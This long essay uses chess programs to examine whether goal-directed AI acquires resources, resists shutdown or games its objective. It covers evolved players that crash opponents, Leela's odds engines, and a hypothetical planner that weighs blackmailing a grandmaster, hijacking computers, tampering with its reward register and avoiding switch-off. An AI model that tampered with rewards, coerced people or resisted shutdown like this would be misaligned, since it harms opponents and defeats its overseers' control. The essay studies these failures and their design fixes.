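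In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* on the discussion site LessWrong. Omohundro had relied on a theorem that a sufficiently consistent agent acts as if it were maximising some expected utility. Shah pointed out that any behaviour can be described this way. For example, Stockfish perfectly maximises a utility function that awards 1 whenever the program plays the move Stockfish would play, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches likewise maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches. We therefore can't infer that a program will resist being switched off just because it maximises some utility function. Shah wrote that Omohundro had to begin with systems that already had goals to reach conclusions like that.

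In the comments, one reader said that a chess program seems "fully goal-directed", yet superhuman engines had never tried to kill other programs on the same computer to use their memory and play better. The reader doubted that any theory of goal-directed systems would be useful if it could not explain this. Someone also suggested that a tree search would never find such a strategy, though a chess player produced by evolution might.

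Another commenter replied with a story about how a program like AlphaZero could come to do it. A search has to store the positions it examines, and their number grows exponentially as the search goes deeper. Programmers usually cap the memory a search can use, but they might forget to, set the wrong cap for the machine, or limit the depth of the search instead of the number of positions. The search could then use up all the computer's memory.

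The result depends on the operating system. Linux, for example, lets programs reserve more memory than the computer has, because they rarely use all of it. If memory runs out, Linux kills a program to free some, and this is not always the program that made the last request. Suppose a computer has 32 gigabytes of memory, with 20 used by the chess program, 10 by a video editor and 2 by the system. The chess program asks for more, and Linux kills the video editor. The search tree can now grow from 20 gigabytes to 30.

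The program might learn from this. In AlphaZero, a neural network influences whether the search spreads across many moves or goes deeply into a few. If searching widely early in a game tended to free memory for later, and the program did better as a result, training could strengthen the habit. The program would learn to spread its search until memory ran out and then use the freed memory, without ever interacting directly with the video editor or representing it in any way.

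The story depends on three conditions:

1. The program's way of searching or playing changes something about a machine.
2. The change makes the program more likely to win.
3. Training strengthens the habit that produced the change.

AlphaZero, as DeepMind trained it, does not seem to meet all of these conditions. According to Silver and colleagues, it ran 800 simulations for each move in training, and because that number was fixed, extra memory would not have let it search more. Even if it had, AlphaZero was playing both sides, so both players would have become stronger and neither would have won more often. The formula AlphaZero minimised also had no term for the size of the search. A faster machine could have helped in the match against Stockfish, where each program had a minute per move, but AlphaZero had finished learning by then.

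The commenter acknowledged part of this difficulty, conceding that AlphaZero's network might be unable to distinguish the benefits from noise. A variant in which the network directly controlled the growth of the search tree would have a better chance of detecting them. Training the program in games against an opponent on a different computer, with a time limit instead of a fixed number of simulations, would also help.

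Suppose someone built such a variant. Searching widely at the start of a game wastes effort on poor moves, which costs it, say, one win in every hundred games. If the operating system then kills another program, the extra memory gains it three. If a proportion q of its training games take place on computers with something suitable to kill, the average gain per hundred games is

3q − 1

The habit improves results only if q is more than a third. On a computer that runs nothing but chess, training would remove it. The gain would also have to be large enough to distinguish from luck in individual games. Even with q at 1, the habit would raise a score of 50% to only 52%, and a difference of that size would reach twice the typical random error only after about 2,500 games. A self-play system that plays millions of games could detect it, but a programmer who tries out a new setting over a weekend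 might miss it.

Programmers do use results in this way when they tune the settings of ordinary engines. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* explains that small sets of test positions are a poor guide to playing strength. Programmers therefore have the engine play many games against a reference opponent and measure the win rate, which doesn't show why one setting did better than another. If both engines were running on one computer without memory limits, a setting that used more memory might win because the operating system sometimes killed the opponent. The tuning procedure would keep that setting just as it would keep one that led to better chess. A fixed memory allowance for each engine would prevent this.

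One reply to the story was that the whole danger lay in details such as these, and that a programmer could fix them by capping the program's memory, without any theory of goals. A cap would fix this particular leak once someone had noticed it. Because the problem lay in such details, an abstract description of the program as taking in a position and returning a move would not have revealed it.

Another participant warned against concluding much from the fact that no engine had behaved this way, since the behaviour might take longer to appear than anyone had run the programs. Someone replied by asking what mechanism would ever produce it in Deep Blue. More time alone would not be enough, because Deep Blue does not learn from the games it plays and could run for a thousand years without strengthening a habit. The good record of classical engines is what one would expect if the closed-search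 argument is right. It is weaker evidence about learning programs, few of which have trained under conditions where the habit would be rewarded.

### The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents

The commenter had no example of a chess program doing this, but modelled the story on a real case from another game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this case and other accounts from researchers who use evolution to design programs. They create many variants of a program and give each a score, known as its fitness. They then copy the best variants with random changes to make the next generation, and repeat the process.

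In 1997, students in a graduate class on artificial intelligence wrote programs to compete at a version of tic-tac-toe where the aim was to get five in a row on a board with no edges. Most of the programs searched ahead, but one used a neural network that had evolved by playing. Its way of encoding moves allowed very large coordinates, so it could place its mark an enormous distance from the rest of the game. The network evolved to do this immediately, and it won many games because opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

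All three conditions held. A move changed the state of the opponent's program, the crash counted as a win, and evolution kept the networks that won. The network only returned a pair of coordinates, as it would have for a sensible move, and needed no information about memory.

The case contradicts one claim in the Utrecht post, that it makes no difference whether a program uses search, neural networks or evolution. A program that searches ahead works out what a move leads to under the rules of the game. Under the rules of tic-tac-toe, a mark a million squares away is a wasted turn, and more search would only confirm this. Evolution instead selected programs by their results in actual matches, which ran on computers with limited memory.

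A defender of the post could answer that the player still only made moves, and that its designers had defined a larger space than they realised. That seems right, and it preserves the definition. But it makes the objection much less reassuring, because nobody can tell from the rules of the game where a program's search space ends. Lehman and colleagues remark that researchers often learn from evolution that they asked for something quite different from what they thought.

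Chess leaves less room for this trick because the board has only 64 squares and a knight cannot jump to a distant one. But a bug in the opponent could still make something similar possible. Suppose the opposing program crashes whenever a pawn becomes a knight, which is legal but rare, and the server scores a crash as a loss. An engine such as Stockfish would promote to a knight only when that was the best move in the position, since its search assumes the opponent will keep playing. A program that evolved over thousands of games against this opponent would tend to promote to a knight whenever it could, and might sacrifice pieces to get a pawn to the far side of the board. Checking the list of 4,672 moves would not reveal this strategy, since there is nothing wrong with any individual move.

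The tic-tac-toe story shows that this can happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, which excluded evolved programs that played normally. The accounts are first-hand, however, and the mechanism is simple enough to understand afterwards. Lehman and colleagues warn that this ease can make such results seem more predictable than they were.

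In some contests, the aim is to destroy the other program. *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024) describes programs that share a block of computer memory and compete to survive by overwriting one another. Programs written by human competitors usually overwrote consecutive bytes, but some of the evolved programs wrote a byte at every 256th address. Most opponents were long enough to fill at least one row of 256 bytes, so the spaced writes reached their code faster. In a memory of 65,536 bytes, 256 spaced writes would touch every row, while 256 consecutive writes would cover only one.

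Nobody would call this a side effect or an escape from the game, even though these programs act on their opponents more directly than the tic-tac-toe player, which only chose a square. Whether an act counts as an ordinary move or an unintended exploit depends on what the designers meant the contest to be about. That distinction does not tell us what either program was aiming for.

### Would the habit survive a change of machine?

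The chess program in the memory story behaves as Omohundro would predict in one respect, which is that it takes memory from other programs and wins more games as a result. Whether acquiring memory is one of its goals depends on what it would do if its usual method stopped working.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, uses a similar test. It says a system wants something if it keeps returning to that target whatever obstacles it meets, and makes no claim about what the system feels. We would not say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

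Suppose we move the chess program, which has a habit of searching widely until memory runs out, to three new computers without further training. On the first, the operating system kills whichever program is using the most memory. That is the chess program, so it forfeits the game, and the same thing happens in the next one. On the second, memory is plentiful but a video editor is using most of the processor. The chess program would gain a great deal by stopping the editor, but searching widely does not stop it, and the program tries nothing else. The third computer caps the chess program's memory at a safe level. The program still searches widely at the start of every game, and loses one extra game in a hundred without gaining anything in return.

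Someone who took Dennett's intentional stance and credited the program with a desire for memory or computing power would make wrong predictions on all three computers, while someone who predicted only that it would search widely early on would be right each time. On this evidence, the program pursues good results on the board and has a habit that used to help through its effect on the computer. Acquiring memory is not an instrumental goal for the program, because it does not change its behavior based on whether it gets any.

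The tic-tac-toe player fails in the same way. If its opponent had stored only the occupied squares, a mark a million squares away would have taken no more memory than any other. The player would have wasted its first turn, and nothing in the story suggests it would have looked for another way to crash the opponent.

Further training could change these results. If the chess program kept training on the computer that shuts it down, wide searches would lead to losses and the habit would fade. Over many more games, training might find a different side effect that helped on the new machine. In that sense, the training process and the program together can keep finding ways to win through trial and error, even though the program alone cannot. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks foresight. The same is true of this kind of training, which can strengthen a habit only after some version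 of the program has stumbled on it and won.

Some cases fall in between. In the memory story, the program already responds a little to its circumstances, because it changes its style of search once memory is free. A program trained on a hundred kinds of computer might have a hundred such responses, and on any of those computers it would look as though it wanted memory. Trying it on a computer unlike all of them would test whether it did. To pass, it would need a way to tell that this computer was different, such as a record of how quickly its search was running, and a way of affecting the computer that it had not already practised. A program that receives only the board and controls only its next move has neither. It could still do damage by habit, and the owner of the video editor would lose the same unsaved work as if the program had wanted memory.

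## What does "good at chess" mean, and why does it matter?

Whether a chess program could gain anything from the world outside the board depends on what counts as playing better. People who call a program good at chess may mean that its moves are good, that it is strong for the computer it runs on, that it gets good results against particular opponents, or simply that it wins.

These yardsticks give different results in a lost position. Suppose the program plays Black and has only a king, on h7. White has a king on g5 and a queen on e7, which is giving check. The black king can move to g8 or h8, and in either case White can force mate in two more moves. But if the king goes to h8, White might mistakenly move the queen to f7 to shut it in. Black would then not be in check but would have no legal move, so the game would be a draw by stalemate.

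### Perfect moves

A move is perfect if it keeps the minimax value of the position, so that a won position stays won and a drawn one stays drawn. Since chess has a finite number of positions, a perfect player could in principle be a table that lists one move for each position. The rules on repeated positions and on long stretches without a capture would make the table larger, but still finite.

Programmers build such tables backwards, starting with every checkmate, such as the one with White's king on g6, White's queen on g7 and Black's king on g8. They then mark the positions where White can mate in one move, then those where every black move leads to a marked position, and so on. In the example, once the black king is on g8 or h8, White moves the king to g6, which leaves Black a single legal move, and then mates with the queen on g7. The procedure marks both of these positions as won for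 White, and then marks the position with the black king on h7 as lost for Black, since the king can only move to g8 or h8. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw.

Complete tables now exist for all positions with up to seven pieces, about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ of them. In February 2026 the chess website Lichess announced tables for some positions with eight. According to Lichess' *Op1*, these are the positions where a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until one side captures something, so the programmers could build these tables without first building most of the other eight-piece tables. The new tables hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions and take up about 69 terabytes. They include only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games. Lichess says it does not expect a full eight-piece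 set in the foreseeable future.

A table for the whole game would be vastly larger. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) estimates how many legal positions it would cover. He constructed a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements that includes every legal position, then drew two million at random. For each one, he and his collaborators found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. A little over 5% were legal, which gives about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, with a margin of error below 1%. This is below the upper limit of 1.78 × 10⁴⁶ that Chinchalkar proved in 1996, according to *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021).

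A player with this table would need no understanding of chess and no information about its opponent, its computer or anything else. In a famous 1984 game between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move to draw, a bishop move into the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, but the Lichess table shows it instantly.

At the compression Lichess achieved, the full table would take about 10³⁰ times as much storage as the new eight-piece tables. A robot that aimed to build it would therefore have a use for other people's storage as well as its own. But once a player has the table, more hardware cannot improve its moves.

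Even what counts as perfect play depends on which rules the table follows. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes a position in the new tables that takes 584 moves to win. In a real game, the opponent could claim a draw long before that, because the fifty-move rule allows a claim after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

For the lone king on h7, both moves are perfect, because the position is lost whichever square the king goes to. Both moves even last equally long against best play. A player can therefore make only perfect moves and still lose, and the table doesn't rate the corner higher, even though White might allow stalemate there by mistake. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run a group of handicap-playing engines, raised the same puzzle in a forum thread, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), asking why one move is better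 than another if giving up a rook and moving the king both lead to checkmate against perfect play.

### The best program for a given computer

No computer can hold the full table, so programmers have to aim for something less than perfect play. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, describes the same difficulty in defining intelligence. Economists define a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility, but that definition is not much help to an engineer because no machine can meet it. "We can't even maximize utility on a chessboard", Russell points out, and the real world is far bigger and its rules are unknown.

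Russell's solution was to judge whole programs instead of single actions. A machine with fixed speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs. If it has room for a program of 1,000 bits, for example, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to choose from. For a given range of situations, at least one of these must do as well as or better than all the others:

bounded optimal program = the p, among the programs machine M can run, with the highest average score over the situations E

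The bounded optimal program may make mistakes, including some that a person would avoid. It only has to do better on average than any other program that could run on the same machine.

Such a program has to choose carefully what to spend time on. Russell developed a method for this, which he calls rational meta-reasoning, and used it to control the search in game-playing programs. The program estimates how much each possible calculation would improve its decision, and does the most valuable one first. It doesn't need to work out how it would win after a silly reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. With the lone king on h7, a short search shows that both moves lose to good play, so a program that considers only good play might as well move at once.

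The same trade-off helps explain a well-known weakness of Stockfish. Chess players call a position a fortress if one side has fewer pieces but the other side cannot break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but Black can safely move the king back and forth indefinitely. A person can see that this is a draw. Stockfish scored it as clearly winning for White until its search came close enough to the fifty-move limit to find the draw. The limit is fifty moves by each player, or a hundred half-moves, so a search that stops after forty half-moves ends every line with White still ahead. According to the essay, the neural-network engine Lc0 does no better.

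One commenter on the essay explained why Stockfish's developers had not fixed this. They accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games, and fortresses are so rare that handling them had not added enough playing strength to justify the extra complexity. Suppose checking for fortresses would gain half a point in one of every thousand games, but would slow the search enough to lose one point in every three hundred. The program without the check would score better overall, though it would misjudge positions that a beginner gets right.

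The developers report that Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, thanks to changes in its search. The older failures are still good evidence that an engine can beat everyone without understanding every position. But the engine lacked only an understanding of the board. To recognise the draw, it had to work out that the rooks could never get through, and knowledge of people or computers would not have helped.

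Russell's definition specifies the machine, so a program cannot improve its score by acquiring more memory. People who compile engine ratings also try to hold the machine fixed. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, says the volunteers who test engines for these lists adjust their main time limits to match a single model of processor. Lc0 runs on a graphics card, so comparisons with it are less exact.

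The definition assumes fixed hardware, but in practice the testers have to keep it fixed. If a program can take another program's memory by crowding it out, as in the story about the learning engine, the test doesn't quite match the definition. Which program is best also depends on the situations in E. If E contains only perfect opponents, it makes no difference whether the lone king goes to g8 or h8, but if E includes beginners, the best program goes to h8.

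### Ratings and opponents

Chess ratings measure results against opponents. The usual system is named after Arpad Elo, and it predicts a player's average score per game from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player rated R against an opponent rated Q, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

Two players with the same rating expect ½ each, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. The fortress essay gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's, as 2882. The difference is 818 points, so

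E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−818/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.991

Stockfish would therefore score about 99 points in a hundred games, on average. According to the essay, Carlsen's one point would almost certainly come from two draws.

An engine this far ahead has almost no room to improve its score against people. Stockfish's developers report that the newest version, Stockfish 19, gains up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18. That gain would raise its expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 56%, but against Carlsen only from 99.1% to 99.3%, or one extra point every five hundred games.

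All of this assumes the two ratings belong on the same scale, which is doubtful. Engines get their ratings mostly from playing other engines, and even one engine's rating varies from list to list. In September 2026, Banks rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, and at 3829 in Chess324, another shuffled variant. Stockfish led the Chess324 list but was 8 points behind an engine called Reckless in Fischer Random, a difference within the margin of error. The ratings are useful for comparing engines on the same list, but the 264-point gap between the lists doesn't show that Stockfish is that much better at Fischer Random.

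Two players who never make a mistake can still have different ratings. Suppose, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, that the starting position is a draw, and that both players have the full table. One picks at random among the moves that keep the draw, and the other picks whichever of those moves its opponent will find hardest to answer. If the first scores 60% against a grandmaster and the second scores 90%, their ratings will be about 310 points apart.

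### Playing a queen down

Strong players have long given weaker ones a handicap, or odds, by starting without one of their own pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds to test how much extra material it would take to beat Stockfish 14. The engine's estimated rating was 3549 and titotal's was about 1100, giving titotal a nominal one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. Stockfish played at the highest level on Lichess, with one second per move.

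When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. titotal avoided serious mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever possible, so that the extra queen counted for more. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won the first and third games and lost the second and fourth. Without a rook, it won about twenty in a row before titotal drew, and titotal needed about thirty more games to win one. The rook was the least useful of these advantages in the opening because it starts in the corner. By the time the rook could join the game, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lost material. With only an extra knight, titotal lost every game.

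From these games, titotal estimated win rates of about 90% with a queen's advantage, 50% with two bishops and 2% with a rook. The samples are small, and four games with two bishops would be compatible with almost any true rate between 7% and 93%. But the difference between a queen and a rook is much too large to be luck, and the experiment shows that an enormous advantage in skill can fail to make up for a missing queen. This gave titotal a reason to doubt that a superior intelligence must always defeat an opponent with far greater resources.

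But Stockfish is not designed for these games. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, and if every move loses to the best reply, the search gives little guidance about which ones are difficult for a person to answer. A program that models its opponent can weigh the replies by how likely they are:

best move = the m that maximises Σ over r of P(r | m) × V(position after m, then r)

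Here P(r | m) is the probability that this opponent answers m with r, and V is the program's expected score after that reply.

In the lone-king position, suppose one beginner in twenty replies to king to h8 by moving the queen to f7, which is stalemate, and that White wins otherwise. If we count only White's next move, king to h8 is worth 0.05 × ½ = 0.025 points and king to g8 is worth nothing, so the program plays h8. A grandmaster would hardly ever make this mistake, so against one the two moves are worth practically the same.

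Supporters of Lc0, which they call Leela, have built engines on this principle. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) announced a feature called contempt, which adjusts the engine's forecasts of a win, draw or loss. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that the user might set the opponent's rating 400 points lower than Leela's, and Leela then looks for sharper play. In handicap games, Sadler writes, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. The engine often has to accept an even worse position, perhaps by giving up more pawns, to have a chance of winning.

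Contempt alone did not work well when several pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), ordinary networks were especially poor without their bishops, and seemed to play as if the bishops were still there. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, says that the developers therefore trained a special network on games between the contempt version of Leela, playing a knight down, and another engine that imitated strong human players. In an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, the specialised network gave up a knight in each game and won fourteen, drew two and lost two. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, reports that the knight-odds engine later beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast online games.

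The network's information about its opponents is in some ways very crude. White was the stronger player in all its training games, and the network seems to have learned that Black makes human mistakes. That assumption is useful when it plays White but misleading when it plays Black. For Leela to give odds as Black, the developers therefore have to swap the colours before the network evaluates the position.

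These engines complicate the lesson of titotal's experiment. In 2024 Leela Chess Zero rated the performance of its queen-odds engine at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. If these figures are on the Lichess scale, even the lowest would make it a ten-to-one favourite against titotal, whose Lichess rating in longer games was 1600. Without odds, Stockfish 18 and Lc0 are only 13 points apart on the Fischer Random list, so an engine's ordinary rating doesn't predict how well it will play without a queen. titotal's broader claim still holds, since any engine would lose with a large enough handicap, but how large it must be depends a good deal on what the engine has learned about people.

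Kaufman tried a more even contest in 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes how he offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series of thirty fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. At first each side usually had three minutes for the whole game, and Leela scored over 86% in about three hundred games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Titled players played more than four hundred games at this slower speed, and only one, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

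Leela often kept the position closed, so its opponents found it hard to win without giving back some material, and beating it took more than seventy moves on average. Kaufman expected people to do noticeably better with more time to think, but time may matter less than he assumed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which nineteen strong players each had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move, and mostly started a rook ahead. The organisers took the event as a sign that an extra rook may no longer guarantee a master a win, even with that much time.

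Results against people can therefore improve with information that is not on the board. Leela's training supplied some of this information through typical human replies, which the program could use without representing a person. More detailed information might help further. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the players found that Leela usually allowed a draw by repetition when it was far behind, but a draw did little to help them win the prize. A program that had information about the prize could repeat moves in such positions, predicting that the players would try something riskier. It could also reply instantly when its opponent was short of time, so that the opponent could not think during the program's turn.

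The program can do all of this without acting on anything outside the game. It needs only better forecasts of the replies, which it uses to choose its moves and when to make them. These forecasts can help only so much. If exactly one beginner in twenty will fall for the stalemate, the program cannot get more than 0.025 points on average from White's next move, however much else it learns about beginners. To do better, it would have to make the mistake more likely, for example by distracting White, or change something other than the moves.

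### Winning by any means

The last standard counts a game as won if it is recorded as a win. Black could therefore win with the lone king on h7 because White's internet connection failed or because someone altered the file that stores the position. The tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents was excellent by this standard, as was the cheating chess machine in Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence.

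Tournament organisers take care not to use this measure by accident. According to Leela Chess Zero, games won because the engine crashed, stalled or lost its connection would not count in a follow-up challenge in which Leela started without its knights. Players suspected of getting help from another engine could not win the prize. In Jerusalem, the players met at a club, and the organisers set up the event to rule out cheating. These precautions were aimed at people, who know about connections and other engines and can act on that knowledge.

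How much a player could gain outside the game depends on how well it can do inside it:

possible gain = 1 − the best average score it can get by playing

For the lone king against a beginner, the possible gain from cheating is 1 − 0.025 = 0.975 points. For an engine rated 3700 against Carlsen, it is only 0.009, and between two equal players it is 0.5. So if a program aims to maximize its average result against a fixed opponent, getting better at chess reduces what it could gain by cheating. The possible gain is greatest when the program is losing or its opponent is much stronger. A classical engine could not cheat in either case, because its search compares only positions on the board.

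Omohundro's robot is different because its goal depends on how many games it wins. Even if it won every game it played, it would have just as much reason to protect its power supply.

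## How does the answer change with how the objective is defined?

Omohundro's robot counts games won in the physical world, while Stockfish scores positions. The two also differ in what they can understand and do, so comparing them does not reveal how much the objective matters by itself. A fairer test gives the same planner one objective after another. Suppose the planner understands chess, computers and people as well as experts do. It plays on an ordinary chess server, and it can also send messages and run commands. It predicts the consequences of every plan it can think of, then follows the rule

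plan chosen = the π that maximises the expected value of the objective, given that the planner carries out π

### The cheating chess machine

Russell and Norvig, in the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, introduce chess as a task that comes with its objective built in. They contrast it with driving, where a strict goal of safety would mean leaving the car in the garage. But if a chess machine could "reason and act beyond the confines of the chessboard", they write, it might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent was thinking, or hijack computing power. They call this behaviour a logical consequence of making winning the machine's only objective, and deny that it would be unintelligent or insane.

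"Winning" can refer to different objectives. The objective built into chess concerns positions and legal moves, so a noisy audience has no effect on whether a position is checkmate. A machine that bribes the audience to make noise has a different objective, which is to make a particular person lose a game in a particular room. A machine might also be maximising a number in its own computer that the designers use to record its wins.

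Suppose our planner is playing a grandmaster. The position is a draw with perfect play, and the planner expects to score half a point. It is considering four plans, all of which include making the best move now. We assume for now that nobody would catch it cheating. The table shows the expected score of each plan, using invented figures and counting a win as 1. The register is the location in the computer's memory that stores the planner's reward.

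| Plan | Result of the abstract game | Number in the register | Winning in the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on as usual | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take over other computers to play better later | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Blackmail the grandmaster | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewrite the register | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the planner maximises physical wins, it blackmails the grandmaster and leaves the register alone, because changing the register would not make it win. If it maximises the number in the register, it rewrites that number. If it maximises the result of the abstract game, it has no reason to do anything except play.

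One observation may not be enough to tell these objectives apart. If the operators guarded the register so well that attempts to rewrite it succeeded only 40% of the time, and failed attempts earned nothing, a planner that maximised the register would turn to blackmail too. Someone who saw the threatening message could not tell whether the planner was trying to win the game or to maximise the number in the register. Leaving the register unguarded for one game would be a better test.

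### A score for the game alone

An objective for the abstract game can be very short. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of backgammon, where a reward function assigns zero to every change of game state except the last, which gets a number between −192 and +192. (The doubling cube goes up to 64, and the heaviest kind of defeat counts three times.) The chess version gives zero until the game ends, then +1, 0 or −1. Evaluating an early position can be extremely complicated, since its value depends on everything that might follow, but the rule stays the same.

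A planner with this objective may know that the grandmaster has a guilty secret. This knowledge does not change the value of any position, so blackmail scores no better or worse than ordinary play. Since all four plans tie, a planner that broke ties at random might send the threatening message. Its designers would need to add a rule for ties, such as making only chess moves unless doing something else scores higher.

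Part of the outside world matters again if the objective is reworded slightly, to the minimax value of the move that the planner actually sends to the server. Suppose the planner isn't sure which move is best. It has an 80% chance of finding a move that keeps the draw, and otherwise it will send a losing one. By using other people's computers, it could raise that chance to 95%.

search with its own computer: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

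search with other people's computers: 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

The planner now has a reason to take over the computers, but it still has no reason to blackmail the grandmaster, since the minimax value of a move does not depend on how this opponent replies. Of the tricks in Russell and Norvig's example, hijacking computing power can be useful to a machine that only has to return good moves, but hypnosis and bribery are useful only if the objective depends on how the opponent actually plays.

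### Tampering with the reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to receive more. On the chess server, the reward arrives in several steps. The server stores the final position. A small program, the reward function, reads the position and returns 1 for a win, ½ for a draw or 0 for a loss. The planner's computer then writes this number into the register.

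*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The planner could edit the reward function so that it always returns 1. It could instead alter the stored position so that the grandmaster's king appears to be in checkmate. Designers sometimes train the reward function on people's feedback because a good one is too hard to write by hand, and a system may be able to influence that feedback too.

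Animals do something similar. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains, without stopping to eat or drink, until they collapsed. Researchers call this wireheading in both animals and machines.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could not interfere with its own reward signal. Russell explains that its world consisted of 361 points, each empty or occupied by a stone. It had no information about its computer or the code that decided who had won. He then imagines a more intelligent version, AlphaGo++. Because AlphaGo trains against copies of itself, it wins about half its games however good it becomes. AlphaGo++ would look for another way to get more reward. It would notice that nothing on the board accounts for where its opponent's moves come from, and would gradually work out how its computer and code work. It would try out patterns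 of stones to see whether anyone outside could read them, and eventually persuade someone to set its reward permanently to +1. Russell considers this inevitable for a sufficiently capable system that maximises its reward signal.

AlphaGo++ would have a clear motive, since a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing averages zero over these games, but it is harder to believe that it could act on that motive. Its only evidence is the positions of stones, and an opponent that plays as it does would explain most of them. It would also need someone to read its messages. AlphaZero played more than 1,300 chess games a second in training, and nobody was looking through them for messages. Our planner does not face these obstacles, because it starts with knowledge of computers and can run commands.

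Even so, the planner may not gain by tampering. Suppose it has 1,000 games left, wins half of them, and gets one point for each win. Successful tampering would give it all 1,000 points, but if the operators caught it, they would switch it off and it would get none. Tampering is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 50%. If the planner already won 99% of its games, the chance would have to be above 99%. These thresholds assume that the register cannot hold a number larger than 1. A common computer number format goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and if the planner could write that into the register, almost any chance of success would justify the attempt. Chess would then no longer matter to it, but it would still have a reason to protect the computer that held the register.

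The calculation also assumes that the planner aims for the number it receives as a reward. In every game it has played, it received a 1 exactly when it won, so it cannot tell from those games whether to pursue the number or the win. It could find out which one it gets credit for by editing the register once, though it might lose a game by doing so. A planner that already aimed at real wins would have no reason to run this experiment. Training with a reward does not by itself determine which kind of planner the designers get.

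*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that where people can see how tampering would bring in reward, there is no principled reason why a future system designed to maximise reward could not see it too. It also describes design principles that together make both kinds of tampering useless to the system. One way to do this is to have the planner predict the games and score them with its present reward function, rather than predict the numbers it will receive. A future in which it edits the program and then loses 500 games would then count as 500 losses, so the edit gains it nothing.

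If the planner applies its present reward function to the position it predicts the server will store, a forged checkmate still earns a full point. To avoid this, the planner has to predict what happens in the game itself, whatever the record shows. Another drawback for the owner is that the planner has a reason to keep its present reward function even if the owner wants to correct a mistake in it, just as Omohundro's robot resists learning checkers.

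Russell proposes treating the signal as information about the real reward. On this view, the number in the register is evidence of whether the planner won. Forging the number would not change the result of the game and would make it harder for the planner to find out whether its play was succeeding, so the planner has a reason to keep the register accurate. This solution requires the planner to aim at the win itself rather than the number, so the designers still have to define a win in the physical world.

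### One game, many games and never losing

The number of games in the objective also changes what the planner has reason to do. Russell applies Omohundro's argument about shutdown to a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stay on only until the coffee arrives. Likewise, a planner whose objective is to win tonight's game has a reason to keep its computer running for the next three hours, but it gains nothing from a project that takes a month, such as building a copy of itself.

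The planner may still go to extremes during those three hours. If the objective contains only the result, it will choose a plan that does any amount of harm to other people if that raises its chance of winning from 98% to 98.1%. Limiting the objective to one game gives the planner less time, and so limits what it can achieve, but doesn't reduce the harm it would do to win.

"Win one game" is also very different from "win tonight's game". Suppose the planner would have a 60% chance of winning if it started now, but a 99% chance if it first spent a year collecting computers and studying its opponent. Even with a 10% risk that someone switches it off during the year, its chance of winning rises:

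start now: 0.6

prepare for a year: 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891

It would put off the game. A deadline would prevent this, provided that the planner could not interfere with the clock that measured it.

If the planner has to win as many games as possible, it has a reason to protect its power supply, as Omohundro's robot did, because it can win more games the longer it runs. It also has a reason to play quickly. At five long games a day it can win at most 1,825 a year, but two-minute games would allow hundreds of thousands. It could win even more if its opponents agreed to resign on the first move. Omohundro's utility function counts only wins against good players, which excludes wins against beginners but not wins against grandmasters bribed to lose.

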